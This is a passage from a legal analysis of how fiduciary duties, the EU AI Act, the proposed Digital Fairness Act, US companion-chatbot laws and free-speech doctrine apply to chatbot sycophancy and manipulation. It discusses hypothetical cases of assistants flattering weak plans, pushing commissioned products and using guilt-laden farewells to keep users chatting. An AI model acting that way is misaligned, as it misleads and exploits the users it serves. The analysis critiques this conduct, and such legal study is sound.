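4. It recommends action or drafts a document.

In this account, legal practice begins at the second stage and sycophancy appears at the third. A chatbot that drafted the motion after giving an honest assessment would still have practised law without a licence. Nobody needs a licence to review a bakery's finances, recommend soap or take sides in a family quarrel, so these rules cover none of the five cases.

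Restrictions on AI advice can also deprive people of useful help. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, many of whom could not afford one. Winters wants OpenAI to hard-code refusals to questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would block good answers along with bad ones. *Designed to Agree* proposes a narrower remedy. Before recommending action or drafting a document, the system would ask for missing facts and set out the counterarguments. If it learned of a fact such as a deadline or an adverse final judgment, it would stop and refer the user to a lawyer.

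### What a disclaimer would change

Rotella would have every chatbot display the notice "This is not a licensed professional" before the conversation begins, along with a warning not to rely on the chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice. Congress could give companies some protection from lawsuits in return.

That seems a bad trade for users, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI did not weaken its influence. The notice also would not help the bakery owner, because she didn't think she was talking to an accountant. She needed to know that the assistant tends to praise weak plans. Warnings can also stop when users most need them. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that Winters alleges ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician but later stopped.

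California already applies a stricter version of this bargain to human practitioners. People without a medical licence may offer some health services if they tell clients that they are unlicensed. But they lose this protection if they recommend stopping prescription drugs, or if they wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI doesn't qualify, partly because it never disclosed that GPT-4o was unlicensed. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a notice would protect companies against claims over ordinary mistakes, but not over dangerous advice.

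Some state bills go further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026) would prevent a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability for materially misleading information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. That would help the bakery owner, whose assistant's terms might otherwise cap her damages at $100. A New York bill would make chatbot owners liable for advice that only licensed professionals may give (Keckley, 2026, *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators*), but that would not help her. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislatures, would prohibit chatbots from representing that they can give qualified medical or legal advice.

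### The business plan and the shopping agent

If the company behind the assistant owed the bakery owner the duties of a professional adviser, she would no longer have to show that its praise implied a false fact. The assistant had her figures, so failing to mention the shortage of customers would itself breach the duty of candour. The company would also struggle to argue that she shouldn't have relied on the assistant, since clients are supposed to be able to rely on their advisers. She would still have to prove that she would have heeded a warning about the shortage.

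Loyalty in the strict sense adds little here. The company may have earned $20 from her subscription that month, and making it return the $20 would not replace her $60,000. A legislature would also have to say when the duty begins, because it should not cover trivial uses such as generating recipes. It could begin when a user supplies personal facts and asks for a recommendation on a serious decision about money, health or legal rights.

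A duty of loyalty fits the shopping agent much better. The law already treats a person who buys things on someone else's behalf as an agent, and human agents are fiduciaries. If the brand pays the operator a 30% commission, the operator earns $90 on each $300 course of creams. A human agent who took that money secretly would normally have to hand it over to the customer, even if the customer loved the creams. Under the same rule, an operator that made 5,000 sales would owe its customers $450,000. This would remove the profit from secret commissions, but only if a regulator or a class action recovered the money for every customer.

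A duty of loyalty would also matter even if the operator disclosed the commission. The woman told the agent about her skin so that it could shop for her. Using that remark to sell her something she hadn't asked for serves the operator, whether or not she knows who is paying. A regulator would have to show substantial injury under the FTC's unfairness test, but only a conflict of interest under a duty of loyalty.

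The FTC has moved slightly towards this view. *Designed to Agree* describes a policy statement the agency proposed in July 2026 that says secretly steering a model's answers towards goals the user didn't ask for can be deceptive. The statement mainly concerns state AI laws and doesn't mention sycophancy or engagement, but its wording seems to cover hidden commissions.

### When the user wants flattery

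Suppose the bakery owner has already signed the lease, opens tomorrow, and asks the assistant to cheer her up. A list of flaws in her plan would do her little good now, and a loyal friend would probably encourage her. The same encouragement would have been a betrayal a month earlier, when she could still have walked away.

Fiduciary law can accommodate this because clients can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach a duty, if they understand what they are agreeing to. A user who asks for encouragement and knows that it isn't an assessment has consented. Pressing thumbs up or repeatedly choosing the more flattering chatbot doesn't count as consent, because people often don't notice flattery. Consent should also have limits. If someone who has stopped taking medication asks only for support, a loyal adviser would still mention the danger.

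The quarrel is harder because the man's best interests are unclear. He may be happier without his sister, and an assistant that pushed him to reconcile would be substituting its judgement for his. A duty to do whatever is best for the user would encourage such interference. A safer duty of loyalty would only forbid a company from letting its own revenue, or the answer the user hopes for, change an assessment the user has asked for.

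*Designed to Agree* suggests testing the second part much as Jiang and colleagues did, by checking whether a hint about what the user hopes to hear changes the answer. Testers would also change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the user signed the release. A loyal system would respond to the fact and ignore the hint. A system that disagreed with everyone by default would fail, and testers would also count a refusal to answer as a result.

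None of this requires the assistant to be blunt. The bar association's comment on candid advice says lawyers try to sustain the client's morale and may put their advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". An assistant could do the same for the bakery owner by praising her recipes and then telling her the street has half the customers she needs.

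## Statutes on manipulative techniques and companion chatbots

A duty of loyalty would leave judges to decide, case by case, whether an answer put the company's interests first. A legislature can give companies clearer instructions with a statute against manipulation itself. The statute can forbid an effect, such as distorting people's behaviour in a harmful way, whatever method the company uses. Or it can regulate features, for instance by banning pleas to stay when a user says goodbye or by requiring a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The European Union (EU) has mainly forbidden effects, American states have mainly regulated features, and China does some of both.

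### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The first two bans on AI practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. They have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, which the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain in detail:

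- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently.
- The result is significant harm to those people or to someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

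Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for anyone to notice. Manipulative techniques usually exploit biases or weaknesses, and the Commission's examples include persuasive messages tailored with personal data and background sounds that make users anxious. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, according to the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it). An open guilt trip could therefore qualify.

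Distortion means more than a minor influence on behaviour. As in consumer law, an authority can ask how a practice is likely to affect an average member of the targeted group, and need not prove that it changed anyone's decision. If a system tailors its messages closely to one person, the authority can consider the effect on that person instead. This would help in the shopping agent case, because a sales pitch about one woman's skin and a particular wedding might not work on an average shopper.

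The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the European Commission says the effect on each individual must be material. The ban would probably not cover the shopping agent that costs ten million people $20 each. Losing $300 on a course of creams is probably too little as well, but the loss of the bakery owner's $60,000 savings would probably be enough.

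The ban also covers decisions unrelated to buying. It could apply to the voter, whom consumer law doesn't protect, but an authority would still have to find significant harm in his change of vote.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same distortion and harm requirements as the first ban, but does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Poverty counts as a specific situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. A lonely man with a companion chatbot or a woman who dislikes how her skin looks would therefore have to rely on the first ban.

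### Whether sycophancy escapes because nobody intends it

A company could argue that sycophancy is never "purposefully" manipulative, because it is a side effect of training on people's ratings. The ban also covers techniques that have "the effect" of distorting behaviour, but on a strict reading this does not answer the company's argument, because "effect" refers to the distortion and "purposefully" describes the technique. An authority would still have to find that the technique was purposeful, even though it would not have to find that anyone wanted the distortion.

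Under the recital on intent, a company need not intend to cause significant harm, as long as the harm results from a manipulative practice. But a company can manipulate people on purpose without wanting to harm them, so the recital leaves open whether the manipulation itself has to be intentional.

The drafting history supports a broader reading. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that later amendments added systems that merely have that effect. Reading "purposefully" to require a person who intended to manipulate would restore much of the requirement that legislators removed.

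The European Commission rejects the strict reading. It regards a technique as purposefully manipulative if the technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. The Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulation from examples in its training data, or because manipulating people earns it better ratings. The second route is close to how preference training produces sycophancy. The Commission's reading resembles the functional approach of Carroll and colleagues, whose paper its guidelines cite.

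Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate steps to prevent any reasonably likely significant harm. The Commission makes a similar exception for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without its developer intending it to. They might not count as deceptive techniques if the company has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. This exception is weaker for systems used in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

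Companies might argue that this second exception covers flattery. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) classifies sycophancy, including excessive praise and a deferential tone, as a kind of hallucination. But a general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't disclose its tendency to flatter, so it seems insufficient for the exception to apply.

One of the Commission's examples comes close to harmful flattery. A company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but it exploits some users' weaknesses and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack or another serious illness is a foreseeable result, and the company has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the company did not intend this.

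The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may prefer the strict reading. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. Still, lack of intent looks like a weak defence. A developer has a better defence if it tested for sycophancy and took sensible steps to reduce it, so this part of the ban works much like a negligence rule.

### The goodbye and the quarrel under the EU ban

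The companion's farewells probably count as a manipulative technique. They use guilt to keep the man talking, and a company that keeps them because they lengthen conversations can hardly call them incidental. They also change his behaviour, since he stays after deciding to leave. It is less clear that they impair his ability to make an informed decision. He can see the pressure and knows how late it is, although he may not realise that the company profits when he stays.

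Significant harm is harder to show. One lost hour is trivial, but the Commission accepts that brief, reversible harm can become significant if it happens often. If the man stays an extra hour on 200 evenings a year, he loses the equivalent of five 40-hour working weeks. The case would be stronger if he also lost sleep, because the Commission lists insomnia among the possible results of addictive design.

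The guidelines describe two companion apps. The first makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could end in suicide, which the Commission treats as potentially significant harm. The second has a human-like design that makes people use it more but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the ban doesn't cover it. The man's companion falls between the two. An authority would probably need evidence that many users were losing sleep or becoming dependent before it fined the company.

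The ban fits the quarrel less well, although the article covers harm to "another person" and so could count the sister's loss. The assistant gave a one-sided opinion, but the man already knew more about the argument than it did. An authority would struggle to show that a few sentences of agreement substantially reduced his ability to decide whether to ring her. It would also have to show that the estrangement caused significant psychological harm and that the developer could have foreseen that harm. The Commission doesn't hold companies responsible for harm from outside events in users' lives that the companies could not have foreseen.

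The sister could at least complain to the national authority. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can do so, even if they are not a customer. But a fine would not compensate her, so she would need to seek compensation under some other law.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and a country may divide the work among several of them. Ireland, for example, planned to split enforcement of the bans among its central bank, media regulator, data-protection authority and others. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The title of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests that the first real test came only in October and concerned incidents at AI companies rather than manipulation of users. No authority appears to have fined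 anyone under the manipulation ban.

McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that in July 2026 the European Commission added 38 people to its AI Office, which monitors AI companies, and named harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" that its rules address.

So far, older law has done more against companion apps than these newer statutes. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it had no adequate way to check users' ages. The authority didn't have to prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

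To stop apps that create fake nude pictures, EU legislators banned the practice by name instead of relying on the general ban on manipulation. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has forbidden AI systems from generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The new ban doesn't require proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm.

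### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would combine a general rule with a list of forbidden designs. It published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with rules that apply directly in every member state.

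According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new vote on the whole law. For widespread violations across the EU, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

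This proposal fits manipulative farewells better than the AI Act does, because its Article 10 doesn't require significant harm. The Commission also counts lost time among the losses that the measures could prevent, which its impact assessment puts at €13.7 billion a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). But the app's maker could argue that a farewell is part of a conversation, not an "interface", a word that normally suggests buttons and menus. Parliament could remove this doubt by adding manipulative farewells to the list.

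According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal would also require an off switch for addictive features. This would help users who had already recognised the problem. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act may do less for the shopping agent's customer. The Commission had considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the final proposal. Article 12 covers only advertising that profiles children or uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. A remark about disliking one's skin in photographs might not count as health data. The proposal does contain rules on AI agents, but a first assessment by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues,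 *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), left open how well the proposal would protect people who use them.

If the law passes, businesses would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force, so the man in the goodbye case is unlikely to benefit before 2028.

### Companion-chatbot laws

American states have mostly passed narrower laws about companion chatbots. The table compares the main ones with a vetoed bill, a model bill and China's rules.

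| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main rules | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Users of AI companions, of any age | A plan for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm; a notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
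| California's SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | A suicide-prevention plan; a notice if people might think the chatbot is human; for minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 1064 | Children using companion chatbots | No companion for children if it could foreseeably cause certain harms | Attorney general, injured children and their parents | Vetoed in October 2025 |
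| Washington's HB 2225 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | Notices and a suicide-prevention plan; for minors, a ban on listed manipulative techniques | Attorney general and injured users, under consumer law | Passed; due to apply from January 2027 |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Users of any chatbot, of any age | Hourly notices; limits on using conversations for advertising; strict liability for injuries | Public authorities; users, for privacy and notice violations | Model for state legislatures |
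| China's rules on human-like AI | Users of services that simulate a personality and interact emotionally | Reminders about long use; an easy way to leave; special protection for minors | Government regulators | In force since July 2026 |

New York's law defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could remove the unprompted questions and argue that the law no longer applied, even if its app still made users feel guilty for leaving. New York legislators have also drafted a bill, S9051B, that focuses on features.

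An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, leaving mainly notices and protections against suicide and sexual content. The law does not address chatbots that manipulate adults who try to end a conversation.

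AB 1064 came closest to a ban on sycophancy. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs or wishes over accuracy or the child's safety. Almost any chatbot will sometimes do that, so a company that had reduced sycophancy to 1% of answers might still have broken the law. A limit on how often a model flattered children in a standard test would have been easier to meet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that its broad restrictions could amount to a complete ban on minors using these chatbots.

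Washington's law forbids companion chatbots from responding with simulated loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation. That describes the goodbye case almost exactly, except that the man in that case is an adult, so the ban wouldn't protect him. The law also forbids excessive praise meant to make minors emotionally attached or keep them chatting. Oregon passed a similar law, SB 1546, in 2026, which is also due to apply from January 2027 and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation.

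The model bill that Fairplay wrote with EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America protects adults and covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions. It would make companies liable for any injury their chatbots cause to users, even if the companies took all reasonable care, but it doesn't ban flattery or guilt-inducing farewells. The bill doesn't define "injury", so a court would have to decide whether the bakery owner's lost savings count. Companies would also have to assess their chatbots for risks every month, using measures set by the attorney general, who could include tests for sycophancy.

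The model bill's privacy rules would help the shopping agent's customer more. They would bar a company from using a conversation to choose which product to advertise, and they count any promotion that a brand pays for as an advertisement. The agent's use of her remark about her skin would probably break this rule, and she could claim $5,000 without proving what the creams had cost her. If 5,000 customers had similar claims, the operator could owe $25 million, compared with its $450,000 in commissions.

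China's internet regulator published its rules as a draft in December 2025 and finalised them the following spring. Companies that offer emotional companionship must let users leave easily and must end the interaction when asked. This requirement is broader than Washington's list because it covers every way of keeping a user from leaving, and it protects adults too. The draft also prohibited services that damage people's relationships and the use of "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The ban on damaging relationships comes closer to covering the quarrel than any American companion law does, but it is vague enough to include a chatbot that advises someone to leave a violent partner. The ban may also not apply to the general-purpose assistant in the quarrel, which wasn't offering companionship. The rules create no separate right to sue, so users depend on the authorities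 to enforce them.

### Whether disclosure works

Most of these laws rely partly on telling people they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required a similar disclosure since August 2026, according to *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

Such notices can greatly affect people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either sales staff or a chatbot call about 6,200 customers of a financial company to sell them loans. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

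The man in the goodbye case already knows that his companion is a program. The people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment presumably knew this too, and manipulative farewells still delayed their leaving. In Cheng and colleagues' study, labelling advice as coming from AI did not weaken its influence either. New York's reminders are also so infrequent that someone who chats for two hours every evening will see only the notice at the start. The model bill's hourly notices would at least interrupt the conversation, which may help more than the information in them.

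The health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that repeated reminders could also distress isolated users, some of whom confide in a chatbot because it isn't human.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire too. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, so their estimates became less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people. A company that discloses its shopping agent's commission might likewise feel freer to train the agent to sell.

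None of the American laws in the table requires companies to disclose less obvious facts, such as that an assistant tends to praise weak plans or that a company earns more when users stay up late. The European Commission accepts that manipulation can have significant effects despite a notice, so a company that discloses its chatbot's identity can still break the manipulation ban.

### Certainty, evasion and protection for adults

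A company or an inspector posing as a teenager can easily check whether an app complies with Washington's rule on farewells. Under the EU's ban, they would have to estimate how much the farewells impair people's decisions and whether the harm is significant. Because of that uncertainty, a cautious company might remove harmless expressions of warmth, while a bolder one could keep guilt-inducing farewells and argue that nobody had suffered serious harm.

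Rules about features are easier to evade. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective farewell, "I want to say one more thing", worked through curiosity, so Washington's ban on simulated loneliness, guilt and abandonment may not cover it. Companies could comply with that ban and keep people longer by switching from guilt to curiosity. Washington also forbids some other ways of discouraging minors from taking breaks, and that prohibition might cover appeals to curiosity.

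Legislators can avoid listing every manipulative tactic by specifying, as the Chinese rule does, what must happen when a user wants to leave. The rule then applies whether a plea relies on guilt, curiosity or the promise of a secret. An American version could allow one short, neutral reply after a goodbye and no further messages until the user returns. Companies would know how to comply, and inspectors could count violations. The rule would need an exception for users who seem to be in danger, because a companion chatbot should not simply say "take care" to someone who has just mentioned suicide.

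This approach won't work for sycophancy, because no particular phrase or moment identifies it. "Bold and well thought out" is a fair description of some business plans and a harmful one of others. Washington bans only praise given for a particular purpose, but having to prove that purpose raises the problem of intent again. A duty to test for sycophancy and take reasonable steps to reduce it gives less certainty than a ban on a phrase, but it doesn't penalise deserved praise.

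Legislators have reason to protect minors first, because children are easier to influence and fewer people object to restricting what companies may offer them. But age limits work only if the company knows, or has to find out, how old its users are. The extra protections in SB 243 apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives companies some reason not to ask users their age. Checking everyone's age avoids that problem, but adults then have to prove their age before discussing private matters with a chatbot.

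All five cases involve adults, as do several of the lawsuits over delusions. There is little reason to limit a ban on manipulative farewells to minors, since such a ban is hardly paternalistic. The case for limiting a ban on praise to children is stronger, because some adults knowingly want encouragement.

### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt, or override, all the American laws in the table. A valid federal statute prevails over state law if the two conflict or if the statute expressly overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law for AI since then, so the state companion laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them.

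President Donald Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he directed officials to withhold some federal funding from states with laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The policy statement on state AI laws that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 has similar limits, because it isn't a federal statute either.

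Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly build fifty versions of one chatbot. This argument is stronger for rules about training than for rules about notices and farewells, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, while an app can adjust its messages by location. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed comparable protections, so preemption could reduce users' protection.

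The December order also called for a federal law to override conflicting state AI laws, but exempted state child-safety protections. If Congress adopted this approach, Washington's ban on manipulating minors would probably survive. The federal law would be more likely to override New York's notices for adults and any state law that extended Washington's ban to adults. Unless Congress went further, adults could still rely on general consumer-protection and negligence law, which doesn't single out AI.

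## Whether free speech and platform immunity protect a chatbot's words

Even if Congress leaves state chatbot laws in place, judges may strike some of them down under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids federal and state governments to abridge freedom of speech. A developer can still train its own model not to flatter, because the amendment doesn't bind private companies. It does limit private lawsuits, though, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using government power.

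The free-speech objection to rules on sycophancy and manipulation has three steps:

1. A chatbot's answers are speech, or at least its users have a right to receive them.
2. A rule against flattery or persuasion restricts those answers because of their content.
3. Such a restriction has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive.

This argument is strong in the voter's case and weak in the shopping agent's.

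### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive its chatbots' words. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once asserted the rights of men under 21 to challenge a law against selling them beer. But in May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the output was speech.

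The company had relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that social media platforms express themselves when they apply their own rules to choose which posts to show. Judge Conway thought the company had not explained how a language model's output resembled either kind of expression. She drew instead on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

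Goldman replies that speech means stringing words together, so the only sensible question for the judge was who was speaking. He adds that Barrett's hypothetical questions are not binding law. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, warned of "devastating consequences" for First Amendment rights if courts deny that language models produce speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the law has never required a human to produce the words at the moment of utterance, only that the words communicate something.

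On the other side, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* argues that a chatbot's output isn't speech if nobody intends to communicate anything by it. The article cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which describes language models as stitching words together "without any reference to meaning".

But readers can have rights even when the writer has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver Communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not the foreign senders'. Someone who asks a chatbot about history or law has a similar interest in the answer, so courts will probably protect much of what chatbots write.

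That interest is weakest where flattery causes harm. The bakery owner wanted an assessment, and a right to receive information gives little reason to protect an answer that misled her. Even Goldman is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted to the chatbot and harmed himself.

A company can also claim the answers as its own expression. That claim is plausible if it deliberately trained its model to take a position, but less so if it describes the flattery as an unintended side effect of training. In the voter's case, Susser and colleagues would call the slant manipulation only if someone planned it, but a planned slant is also the kind the First Amendment protects most.

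*Garcia* settled, so no appeal court reviewed the speech ruling, and Columbia Journalism Review found in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive answer. Later that month, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage of the case on ordinary precedents. Companies can therefore be liable for a chatbot's words even if those words are speech, just as newspapers can be liable for libel.

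### Rules about content and rules about design

How closely a court examines a law depends on what the law restricts.

| Kind of rule | What the government usually has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, pursued by the least restrictive means | A ban on telling users they were right |
| Restricts speech regardless of content | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest, without burdening much more speech than necessary | A limit on messages after a goodbye |
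| Restricts truthful commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, with a reasonable fit between the two | A limit on when an agent may promote paid products |
| Restricts misleading commercial speech | Very little, because the First Amendment doesn't protect it | A ban on hiding a commission |
| Requires businesses to disclose plain facts | A reasonable link to preventing deception, without an undue burden | A notice that a brand pays for sales |

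A ban on flattery restricts speech based on its content, because an inspector has to read an answer to know whether it flatters. It may also favour one viewpoint, which courts tolerate even less. A law would do this if it let an assistant tell the man in the quarrel that he was wrong but not that he was right.

Legislators can try to avoid strict scrutiny by regulating design rather than content. Judge Conway made a similar distinction when she allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI app but not over the ideas in it. Goldman calls the distinction illusory. He argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect without describing what the app does.

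Recent rulings on social media partly support him. Arkansas banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they knew could have certain harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the law because it prohibited "a substantial amount of protected speech". Virginia limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless their parents chose otherwise. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) explains that a federal judge blocked that law too, although the state defended it as a neutral rule about the time and manner of speech.

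Narrower rules have done better in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block most of California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors, although it blocked a rule about hiding the number of "likes" on a post. Courts can block a rule even if it is called a design rule, but a limit on one feature is more likely to survive a challenge than a ban on every harmful design.

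Washington's ban on simulated loneliness, guilt and abandonment depends on what a chatbot says when a user says goodbye, so a company could argue that the ban regulates speech based on its content. A law that limited the number of messages a chatbot could send after a goodbye would be easier to defend in court, because it would apply whatever the messages said. The state could cite De Freitas and colleagues' evidence that farewells that use these tactics work against what users want.

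### Why a ban on flattery would probably fail

In the video-game case, California relied on studies linking violent games to aggression in children. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed at most a correlation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media, such as cartoons. The law therefore failed strict scrutiny.

A state defending a ban on flattery would have better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues, among others, ran randomised experiments. But the company would point out that Ibrahim and colleagues found only small effects over three weeks, and that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* people made better decisions with a flattering assistant than with no assistant. It could also propose a less restrictive measure, such as a candid mode that users can switch on. Courts would probably strike down a general ban on chatbots flattering adults.

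General laws are safer because they don't single out speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised to keep sycophancy below 5% on a named test could hardly claim a free-speech right to break that promise.

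Negligence claims over advice are less certain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly to avoid discouraging the spread of ideas. The company behind the bakery owner's assistant would cite this case. She would reply that a book is written for the public, whereas the assistant reviewed her own figures at her request, as an accountant would. People can sue accountants and doctors for careless advice, even though the advice consists of words. Balkin relied on this tradition when he argued that fiduciary duties for online companies could be compatible with the First Amendment.

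### The Florida State University suits

The next important ruling may come from the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

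Survivors have sued too. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports the case of one survivor, Reese Gourley. A bystander who filed in July blames the chatbot's "sycophantic assistance".

OpenAI has publicly argued that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, agrees and argues that the questions did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi argued in October that the company could not shield its conduct with the First Amendment.

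Speech that helps a criminal is not always protected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended murderers to use the book. Nobody has shown that OpenAI had a similar intent, and many people who mean no harm would find it useful to know when a student union is busy.

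Joshi also alleges that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to recognise the danger and alert someone that the police might need to investigate. The free-speech objection is weaker against this claim because it faults the company for failing to act, regardless of what ChatGPT said. But FIRE warns that people would then have to choose between giving up these tools and risking a visit from the police.

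### Section 230 and generated text

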